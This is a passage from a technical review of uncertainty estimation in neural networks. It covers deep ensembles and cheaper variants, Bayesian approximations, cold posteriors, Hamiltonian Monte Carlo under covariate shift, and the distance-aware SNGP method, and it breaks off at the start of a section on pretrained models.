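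Disagreement also improves the ensemble's score. If the picture does show a cat, the five networks in the second case have an average Brier score of 0.442, while the ensemble, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, scores 0.25. The difference of 0.192 equals the variance of the five probabilities. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity to show that an ensemble's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores. The same is true of NLL, though a single member can still beat the ensemble on either score.

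### Why different seeds lead to different networks

All the members see the same data, so their disagreement must have another source. Training can be pictured as a descent through a landscape in which each position is a setting of all the weights and the height is the training loss. The landscape has many low places, and the seed affects which one a network reaches. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested the idea that ensembles do well because their members end up in different low places, while the common Bayesian approximations explore the surroundings of only one.

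"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compared the weights and predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The weight measure was the cosine of the angle between two networks' weight vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The prediction measure was the share of test images that two networks labeled differently. Snapshots from one training run were similar by both measures. Networks trained from different starting weights had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and gave different labels much more often.

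They then generated variants of a single trained network with four methods, such as switching off random units or drawing weights from a bell curve fitted to the last steps of training. Some variants had very different weights from the original but made similar predictions. To see whether separate training produced better variety or just more errors, Fort and colleagues divided disagreement by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. The separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and variety than any of the four methods produced, and this advantage grew with harder tasks and stronger networks.

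Separately trained networks still made overlapping errors. By the paper's formula, two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on about 19% of pictures if their mistakes were unrelated. Real pairs disagreed less than such calculations predict, so other methods could produce more variety.

Diversity among the networks matters more under shift, because averaging near-copies of an overconfident network gives an overconfident result. Networks from separate runs disagreed more than variants of a single run, and this gap widened on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, disagreement was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots from one run and 0.034 for the simplest Gaussian method.

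Fort and colleagues also separated the two effects of a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Varying either one made the trained networks differ, but the starting weights mattered more. A curved path of low loss usually connects two trained networks, although a straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. The predictions change along the curved path even though the loss hardly does.

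### Cheaper ensembles

Several groups, most of them with members at Google, tried to get the same variety for less computing. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let all members share one set of weights. Member i multiplies each row and each column of a shared weight matrix W by its own factors:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

Here rᵢ and sᵢ hold the row and column factors, and ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the matrices. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. A graphics processor can compute all the members' predictions in one pass.

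Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, fit several subnetworks into one ordinary network, a method they call MIMO (multi-input multi-output). During training, the network receives several different images at once and learns to label each one. At test time, it receives the same image in every input position, and the user averages the answers. Prediction also takes a single pass through the network.

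A third line of work tried to make ensemble members more varied rather than use fewer computing resources. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues, 2020) varied the training settings as well as the seeds and selected members from a random search. The resulting ensembles outperformed ordinary deep ensembles on image classification. The paper also introduced a version based on BatchEnsemble that needed fewer resources and outperformed the original BatchEnsemble.

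In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues tested whether BatchEnsemble's members differ enough to count as an ensemble. They followed the 2019 benchmark's procedure on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and four members per ensemble. The last three columns of the table show results on the strongest corruptions.

| Method | Weights (millions) | Training time | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement |
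|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 | 15 min | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| Dropout | 11.17 | 18 min | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 75 min | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 min | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble was about as miscalibrated as the single network, and its members' predictions hardly differed. It saved memory but little training time, because every member trained on every example. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and predictions. They may be so similar because multiplying rows and columns can produce only a tiny fraction of the weight settings available to separate networks.

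Wen and colleagues reported much better results in 2020, using larger networks that trained for several times as long. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale and suspect that much of the original gain came from the larger networks. They did not repeat the experiment at the original size, so the question remains open for large networks.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using tabular data and time series, finding that BatchEnsemble generally matched deep ensembles. In one test, networks were trained to predict California house prices from data that excluded extreme values of two features, then tested on those extreme values. Both kinds of ensemble had a typical error of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for a single network.

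The deep ensemble's members disagreed roughly five times as much as BatchEnsemble's, but this was not an advantage here. Both methods overstated their uncertainty, the deep ensemble by more. A typical error of 0.18 corresponds to a variance of about 0.03, but BatchEnsemble predicted 0.11 on average and the deep ensemble 0.42. The single network understated its uncertainty, predicting a variance of 0.04 when its errors implied about 0.29. Whether BatchEnsemble is an adequate substitute for a deep ensemble therefore depends on the task, and a user can check by measuring how much BatchEnsemble's members disagree.

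### Is the benefit only extra capacity?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one member, so it might do better only because it is bigger. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in the 2019 benchmark by doubling the width of single networks, and found no gain under medium to strong shift. Abe and colleagues at Columbia University later reached an apparently opposite conclusion.

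Researchers compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score (not divided by the number of classes) of about 0.084 on the ordinary test pictures and 0.210 on a newly collected test set that networks find harder. Both also improved over a single small network on largely the same pictures. The correlation between their improvements on each picture was 0.81 for the ordinary pictures and 0.76 for the new ones, about what one would expect from two ensembles of equal quality.

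Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with more than 200 single networks. A single network's held-out accuracy closely predicted its accuracy on their shifted test sets, and the same relationship held for ensembles. The pattern was similar for NLL and the Brier score. An ensemble did better on shifted data than its members, but only by as much as its better held-out score would predict.

The two studies chose their single networks differently. Ovadia and colleagues enlarged the network by a fixed amount, while Abe and colleagues chose a network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary test data. Doubling a layer's inputs and outputs gives it about four times as many weights, still far fewer than an ensemble of ten has. If the wider network also gained less held-out accuracy than the ensemble did, it would be expected to gain less under shift, based on either study's results. The two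 sets of results are compatible on accuracy and the Brier score.

The results are harder to reconcile on calibration. Abe and colleagues found little relation between a single network's ECE on ordinary data and its ECE on shifted data, so a large network that matches an ensemble on ordinary data may not match it on shifted data. With a related measure on ImageNet, single networks fell into two groups according to their design, one well calibrated under shift and one poorly calibrated. An engineer would have to choose the right kind of large network and could not identify it by testing on ordinary data. Abe and colleagues' main comparisons also used newly collected pictures, a milder shift than the strong corruptions under which the double-width networks failed.

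A single network with extra capacity can therefore replace an ensemble in some cases, but widening a network does not guarantee that it will match one. Abe and colleagues still describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and they note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

Abe and colleagues also objected to the idea that disagreement between members adds information about unfamiliar data. They grouped inputs by the average uncertainty of the individual members. Within each group, disagreement was about the same on ordinary and shifted data. Disagreement was higher on shifted data overall only because each network was less certain there, which could have been measured with a single network. They therefore advise caution in treating disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

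### El Niño forecasts in a warming climate

This second objection does not hold everywhere. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) studied forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, and found cases in which disagreement rose while the individual networks' predictions became more certain. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks on climate model simulations, using simulated years up to 1949 for the first, 2024 for the second and 2098 for the third. Each network used three months of ocean temperature, ocean heat and wind to predict which of four states the Pacific would be in over each of the next 24 months. They tested all three ensembles on separate simulations of the whole period, which included strong warming in the 21st century.

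The forecasts got worse from the early to middle 21st century, and disagreement among the members rose from about 2040. Both changes were larger in the two ensembles that had not trained on the later climate. The mean entropy of the members' predictions, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, fell slightly for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, even as those forecasts got worse. Someone who looked only at the individual networks' probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the climate had become more predictable.

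The difference from Abe and colleagues' result may come from the amount of noise in the task. For forecasts a few months ahead, where the outcome is fairly predictable, entropy and disagreement rose together, much as they did for photographs. As the forecasts got longer, this link disappeared and then reversed. Photographs usually have clear labels, so results from them may be a poor guide to tasks where much of the outcome is chance.

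Disagreement among the networks was a better warning than entropy, but it did not measure how large the errors would be. It rose by similar amounts regardless of the state of the Pacific, although forecasts that started from La Niña, the cool state, deteriorated most. It also can't reveal a shift that changes how inputs relate to outcomes but leaves the inputs looking the same.

The study also found that averaging left the ensemble underconfident on familiar data. The entropy of an average is never lower than the mean entropy of the members, so averaging tends to reduce confidence. This helps when the members are overconfident, but these networks were already well calibrated on familiar data, and the ensemble was more accurate than any of them. For forecasts up to three months ahead, the best single network had a better NLL than the ensemble. Temperature scaling largely corrected this.

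### Networks that agree too much

On some data, networks trained from different random seeds make almost the same predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) examines graph neural networks, which are designed for data made of linked points, such as molecules or roads. Each layer of these networks updates the description of each point with information from the points linked to it.

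In computer vision, an ensemble usually gives the right answers about 20% more probability than a single network does. On graph datasets, the gain from an ensemble of five was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression. Most of the regression gain came from slightly better predictions, with little improvement in the uncertainty estimates. Under distribution shift, the gain stayed below 3%. On a map of road speeds, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.39, compared with 2.51 for a single network and 1.37 for a rule that made the same prediction for every road.

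Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation. All members fit the training points, so they agree there. Each layer also mixes information between neighbours, so predictions change only gradually from one point to the next. These two conditions keep members' predictions from differing much elsewhere, unless some points are poorly connected to the training data, and the researchers use them to prove an upper limit on disagreement. The proof assumes that the trained networks' predictions change gradually, and it does not analyse the training process.

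Averaging the weights of several members generally gave a worse network, so the members had ended up in different low-loss regions. They still computed nearly the same function. Fort and colleagues' explanation therefore also requires that different regions produce different predictions, which held for their photographs but hardly at all for these graphs.

### What the spread between seeds estimates

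A Bayesian would define epistemic uncertainty as the information that knowing the right weights would give about the answer. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, relate this quantity to something that one can estimate by retraining. For two classes and a large training set, it is approximately

variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability and the variance describes how much the prediction would change with a new sample of training data. If predictions typically vary by 0.05, this gives 0.005 when p is 0.5 and 0.026 when p is 0.95. The same variation counts five times as much when the answer is nearly certain, because more data could then remove nearly all the doubt.

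Jain and Bates estimate the quantity by giving the training examples random weights, retraining, and measuring how much the resulting networks disagree. They prove that this works in the limit of unlimited data. The networks disagree because both the data weights and the random seed change between training runs, whereas a deep ensemble varies only the seed. They compare these two sources of disagreement on four tasks by fitting a line through the results for individual test examples.

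| Task | Effect of changed data, relative to changed seeds | Ensemble disagreement, relative to changed seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The seed mattered more than the data on all four datasets, and ordinary ensembles captured most of its effect. The part they missed was largest for the skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. An ensemble is therefore likely to miss more of the uncertainty in small medical datasets than in large collections of photographs. The proof also assumes that only one setting of the weights describes the data exactly, which Jain and Bates acknowledge is doubtful for neural networks.

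Both sources of disagreement concern the training distribution. Networks that agree on familiar data can extrapolate differently, so they may disagree more on shifted data. The theory does not determine how much more. If a set of X-ray networks all rely on signs of which hospital an image came from, instead of signs of disease, they may all make the same wrong prediction.

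## Bayesian approximations and distance-aware networks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Bayesian inference has a stronger theoretical basis, but nobody can carry it out exactly for a modern network, so the Bayesian methods in the 2019 benchmark were all approximations. In 2021 a group from New York University and Google used enough computing power to get close to the exact calculation. Their approximation outperformed a deep ensemble on ordinary test images but did worse than a single standard network on heavily corrupted ones.

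### Averaging over all plausible weights

Before seeing any data, a Bayesian chooses a prior p(w), a distribution over weight settings w. For neural networks it is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The training data D turn the prior into the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct labels of the training examples. The prediction for a new input x is the average over all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

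p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose only two settings, A and B, were possible, with equal prior probability, and A's likelihood was four times B's. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2. If A gives a new picture a 90% probability of being a cat and B gives it 30%, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%.

A real network can have millions of weights, and its posterior has many peaks and ridges, so the integral can't be solved exactly. Ordinary training avoids the integral by looking for one setting with a high posterior probability, which would be A in the example. The highest point of the posterior is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a bell-curve prior, finding it means training as usual with an added penalty on large weights.

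### Three approximations and their costs

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to fit as closely as possible. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a widely used version, Bayes by Backprop, in which every weight has its own bell curve with a mean and a variance. Training maximizes

E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average log-likelihood for weights drawn from q. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), such a network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. Each prediction also takes several passes through the network, each with newly drawn weights.

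The main weakness of the usual version, called mean-field, is that it makes the bell curves independent of each other. Suppose two input features are always equal in the training data, so only the sum of their weights matters, and the data fix that sum to within about 0.1. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, each weight can still vary by about 0.7, as long as the other moves the opposite way. Independent curves can't represent that condition, so the best fit holds each weight to within about 0.1 and leaves out most of the uncertainty.

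Monte Carlo dropout samples patterns of active units instead of weights. Engineers already used dropout during training to keep networks from memorizing their data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interpreted this training as approximate Bayesian inference. Averaging the network's repeated predictions then approximates the integral, but it takes more time. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports 27.1 milliseconds per picture for ten passes, compared with 3.9 for a plain network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, dropout had a lower ECE than the plain network (0.116 against 0.153) but also lower accuracy (70.0% against 72.9%). The dropout samples are all thinned copies of one trained network, which limits how much they can differ.

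Last-layer methods sample only the final layer's weights, so the rest of the network runs once per input. They can get the distribution over these weights from the Laplace approximation, which centres a bell curve on the MAP estimate and makes it wide in directions where the posterior falls off slowly. These methods fail when the earlier layers compute nearly the same features for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, because the final layer can't recover the difference.

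### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned whether a better approximation would even help. Most of them worked at Google at the time. They raised the posterior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

This temperature T acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which acts on a finished network's scores. T = 1 gives the true posterior. A T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the most probable settings, as if every training example had occurred 1/T times. In the example, T = 0.5 raises the odds of A over B from 4:1 to 16:1, and the prediction rises from 78% to 86%. At T = 0.1 the odds exceed a million to one, so B has almost no effect on the prediction.

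If the prior and the likelihood are right and the calculation is accurate, T = 1 should predict best on average. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They drew weights from the posterior with stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which adds noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving among probable settings. At T = 1, both networks did worse than a single conventionally trained network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL improved greatly at temperatures below 0.1, and the gain lasted down to 0.0001. On the film reviews, temperatures of about 0.01 to 0.2 worked best. Earlier papers had often used cold posteriors without drawing attention to it, and in at least one case because of a programming mistake.

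Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause in the sampling, the likelihood and the prior. The sampler passed their accuracy checks. On small networks with artificial data for which T = 1 had to be best, it agreed with a more exact method and showed no cold posterior effect. Changing the number of examples per training step from 32 to 256 did not remove the effect. They also tested the likelihood by removing common training techniques that have no clear Bayesian meaning, but the result was somewhat inconclusive. The prior seemed a more likely cause. Networks drawn at random from it assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 pictures to the same few classes, and the cold posterior effect grew with the size of the network. But no change in the prior's width removed the effect, and they left the cause open.

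Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, attributed the effect to data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training pictures. When they reran the 2020 code without it, the effect disappeared. They suggest that the copies give a network more evidence than the formula accounts for, so a lower temperature may be a reasonable correction. Augmentation can't explain the effect on the film reviews, where neither group augmented the data. Izmailov and colleagues found T = 1 best for accuracy and NLL there, but they used a more exact sampler and a much narrower prior (variance 1/40 instead of 1).

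Later work found more than one cause of the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which the effect persisted even when the model treated data augmentation in a properly Bayesian way. Other researchers point to dataset curation. If curators discard ambiguous images, the remaining labels are more certain than the standard likelihood assumes.

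Cheng and colleagues tested four families of priors on three image datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The results depended heavily on the approximation method and little on the prior family. Mean-field variational inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while results for the Laplace approximation varied. Since the effect appeared without augmentation, augmentation can't be its only cause. The priors were simple and had fixed widths, so the tests don't rule out an effect of priors designed for a particular network.

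They advise practitioners to tune the temperature on held-out data before spending much effort on the prior. Under dataset shift, this advice has the same weakness as temperature scaling.

### Sixty million passes through the training data

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to find out what the true posterior predicts. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The program gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position by a rule that corrects for numerical error. With enough time, the accepted positions are distributed according to the posterior. Each step uses the whole training set, whereas a step of ordinary training uses a small batch.

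Izmailov and colleagues ran the method on 512 of Google's TPU processors. For CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which left 720 networks. This took more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 200 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the cold posterior study. They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and don't recommend this one for practical use.

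In the table, "same answer" is the share of pictures on which a method chose the same class as HMC. HMC's own figure is one chain's agreement with the other two. The ensemble had 50 members, and no method used data augmentation.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Same answer, clean | Same answer, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
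| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images, where it beat a single network by six percentage points, but it lost that lead on corrupted images and did worse than the single network at high corruption strengths. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than variational inference's were, although people usually consider variational inference more Bayesian. Among four versions of stochastic-gradient sampling, the two that agreed most with HMC on corrupted images were also the least accurate on them.

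HMC did better at recognizing inputs from unknown classes. Izmailov and colleagues used its confidence to separate CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers, and measured the chance of correctly ranking a random pair with one image from each set. HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853, though a specialized detector reached 0.991.

It is uncertain how close HMC came to the true posterior. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard test of whether the three chains agreed, but some individual weights clearly failed it. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the same samples and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. The exact size of the loss under shift is therefore uncertain, but a second study found the same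 weakness in other networks and explained much of it.

### Why accurate averaging fails on corrupted pictures

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) begin *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* with the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 pictures, which people can still recognize easily. HMC classified 44% of them correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network.

Their explanation begins with the corner pixels of MNIST's images of handwritten digits, which are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The network multiplies each of these pixels by a weight, and the product is always zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on the weight and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights moves such a weight to zero, whereas Bayesian averaging draws it at random from the prior. If noise then makes the corner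 grey, each sampled network adds a different random number to its calculations.

A model with two inputs shows what happens next:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In training, x₂ is always 0. The data fix w₁ at 2, while w₂ keeps its prior, a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A new input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, and the correct answer is still 2. The MAP estimate sets w₂ to 0 and predicts 2. The Bayesian average also predicts 2, because positive and negative values of w₂ cancel out, but its standard deviation is now 10. This is good behaviour, because the large standard deviation is a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

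Now pass the result through a ReLU, the common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

prediction = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

The MAP estimate still predicts 2. For the Bayesian average, the value inside the brackets follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 10, and the ReLU sets its negative values to zero. Negative errors then no longer fully cancel the positive ones, so the average rises to 2 × 0.579 + 10 × 0.391, or about 5.1. In a classifier, the same kind of error can cause an input to be assigned to the wrong class.

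Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, not only when an input is always zero. For example, two neighbouring pixels might always have the same value. The weights keep their prior spread in the direction defined by that sum, and any shift that changes the sum lets this spread affect the predictions. In networks that scan a picture with small filters, the same holds for constant sums within the patches that a filter covers.

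Experiments support this account. In an MNIST network, the sampled weights almost exactly followed the prior in directions where the training images hardly varied. Noise along those directions worsened the predictions of the Bayesian average but not those of the ordinary network, while noise along the most variable directions affected both about equally. Bayesian networks performed well on digits shifted sideways, a change that preserves the patterns within small patches.

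| Method | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% |

Methods that need less compute are harmed less because they don't reproduce the posterior's full spread. Deep ensembles average several approximate MAP estimates, and dropout starts from one. In the earlier example with two equal features, mean-field inference held each weight to within 0.1, so it also left little spread for a shift to expose. Its inaccuracy protects it except at pixels that are always black, where an independent bell curve can match the prior exactly. This may be why mean-field inference did worse than the ordinary network on noisy digits. The success of approximate Bayesian methods in the 2019 benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a more exact method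 would be more robust.

Izmailov and colleagues also propose a remedy, a prior for the first layer with this form:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Where the inputs never vary, the prior is now narrow, so the sampled weights stay near zero. For a filter-based network on MNIST, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. Accuracy hardly changed on foggy or brightened digits, because fog and brightening shift the average pixel value. A second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights small, helped with those.

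The first remedy didn't help in a test where ten added pixels indicated each digit's class in training but not afterwards. With the new prior, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0% in one network and stayed at about 64% in another. Those pixels vary a lot in training, so the prior allows large weights on them. The X-ray networks that identified the hospital had a similar problem, and a narrow prior in unused directions would not solve it.

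### SNGP

Liu and colleagues at Google wanted a single network to recognize unfamiliar inputs without the cost of an ensemble. They first asked which prediction is safest when nothing is known about the labels outside the training data. If the aim is the best Brier score or NLL in the worst case, the answer is

p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) × P(familiar) + uniform × P(unfamiliar)

For example, if a two-class classifier gives a picture of an airplane a 99% probability of being a cat, but there is a 10% chance that the picture is the kind it was trained on, the safest probability for "cat" is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 55%.

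An ordinary network does not estimate that chance. Its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, so an airplane far on the "cat" side gets a high probability of being a cat. In two-dimensional tests, deep ensembles and dropout were also confident about points far from all the training data. Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes the network in two places so that its uncertainty depends on distance from the training data.

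The first change keeps the hidden layers from mapping very different inputs to nearly the same features. It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the corrections for two inputs at distance d differ by at most αd, with α below 1, the block's outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. To limit α, the program estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm λ, the most it can stretch a vector, after every training step. If λ exceeds a chosen limit c, it multiplies the matrix by c/λ. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5, ten blocks can shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58 times, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

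The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that treats inputs as related when their features are close. The similarity of two inputs with hidden features h and h′ is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 with distance. An exact calculation would be too slow, so SNGP uses D = 1,024 random wave-shaped features:

Φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(−W h(x) + b)

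W and b are random numbers that stay fixed. The score of class k is Φ(x)ᵀβₖ, where the weights βₖ are trainable and have a bell-curve prior. A Laplace approximation gives their covariance matrix Σₖ through its inverse:

Σₖ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) Φᵢ Φᵢᵀ

The sum on the right runs over the training examples, and pᵢₖ is the probability of class k for example i. The whole procedure is short:

1. At each training step, update the hidden weights and β in the usual way, then apply the limit c.
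2. In the last pass through the data, add up the terms of Σₖ⁻¹, and invert the matrix at the end.
3. For a new input, compute the scores and their variances Φ(x)ᵀΣₖΦ(x).
4. Draw scores from bell curves with these means and variances, and average the resulting softmax probabilities.

Suppose 100 training examples have the same features Φ, of length 1, and each has a probability of 0.9 for some class. The inverse covariance in the direction of Φ is 1 + 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 10, so the variance is 0.1. An input with features at right angles to Φ keeps the prior variance of 1. Its scores are zero for every class because training left β at zero in that direction, so the softmax gives all classes equal probability.

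SNGP therefore relies on weights keeping their prior spread in directions absent from training, which is also what harmed HMC. In SNGP, however, only the output weights have a distribution, and the scores depend on them linearly. So the random contributions cancel in the average score, as in the first two-input model, and only the uncertainty grows.

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer network. The column for unknown classes shows how well each method separated photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures, where 1 is a perfect score.

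| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Unknown classes | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.0% | 72.9% | 0.153 | 0.781 | 3.9 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.964 | 38.1 ms |
| New output layer only | 95.9% | 71.7% | 0.175 | 0.976 | 5.6 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 96.0% | 72.5% | 0.178 | 0.974 | 5.2 ms |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.990 | 6.3 ms |

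Each change alone made calibration on corrupted pictures worse than the plain network's, but together they nearly matched the ensemble in a sixth of the time. The ensemble's advantage was clearer on proper scores such as NLL, which on corrupted pictures was 0.815 for the ensemble, 0.935 for SNGP and 1.059 for the plain network. On the 100-class version, SNGP had a lower ECE than the ensemble (0.117 against 0.138) but again a worse NLL (2.626 against 2.281).

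SNGP's clearest advantage was in recognizing unknown classes, and it kept this advantage on text. A chatbot's language network had to distinguish requests for 150 known services from requests outside its scope. SNGP scored 0.880, the ensemble 0.862 and the plain network 0.757. The image tests used a measure of uncertainty that Liu and colleagues had found to work better for distance-aware networks, which may have helped SNGP. Their extended paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), recommends using both distance from the training data and distance from the class boundary.

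### A prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* that distance from the training data can also mislead. Suppose a model has to find the value that separates two classes. It can classify distant inputs well if all its training examples lie near that value, but it may fail near the boundary if they all lie at the extremes.

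Slavutsky and Blei, at Columbia University, therefore make the prior depend on the new input x*. In the standard formula, the posterior over weights is the same whichever input arrives. They replace the prior p(w) with

p(w | x₁, …, xₙ, x*) ∝ exp( Σ_y [ Σᵢ ln p(y | xᵢ, w) + ln p(y | x*, w) ] )

The outer sum runs over all possible labels y, so the prior uses the inputs but not their true labels. With two classes, an input contributes ln p + ln(1 − p). This is −1.39 when p is 0.5 and −4.62 when p is 0.99, so the prior favours weights that give uncertain predictions. The true labels counteract this preference at the training inputs but not directly at x*, where the prediction stays uncertain unless the training labels determine it.

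In one of their examples, which resembles the black-pixel case, a feature has the same value throughout the training data, so the model can't separate its effect from a constant. When the feature varies in new inputs, the prior changes, and the combinations that fit the training data are no longer all equally plausible under it.

Computing a new posterior for every input would be slow, so a second network learns to produce an approximate one from the input x*. To train this network on shifted data, Slavutsky and Blei draw many small random samples from the training set, which differ from the full set by chance, and penalize uneven performance across them. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the future data. The main version of the proof assumes that every kind of input in the future data already occurs in the training data.

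The method was more accurate than SNGP and two other distance-based methods in six image tests, three with corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and three with photographs of faces. The comparison did not include a deep ensemble. The shifted group made up about 10% of the training pictures and 90% of the test pictures, so the experiments tested a large change in proportions, not a wholly new kind of input. The experiments on real data measured accuracy and prediction error. Only the small artificial examples tested the uncertainty estimates directly, and the method did best on those.

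## Pretraining, scale and the confidence of language models

The networks in the 2019 benchmark were small by later standards, and most learned their task from scratch. Engineers now usually start with a network already trained on a far larger dataset (pretraining) and adapt it to their task with a shorter round of training (fine-tuning). In 2021 and 2022, Google researchers tested whether the confidence of such networks is more trustworthy. It mostly is for image models, but this is harder to determine for language models, because their confidence can be measured in several ways and it is rarely clear which questions lie outside their training data.

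### Image models after 2019

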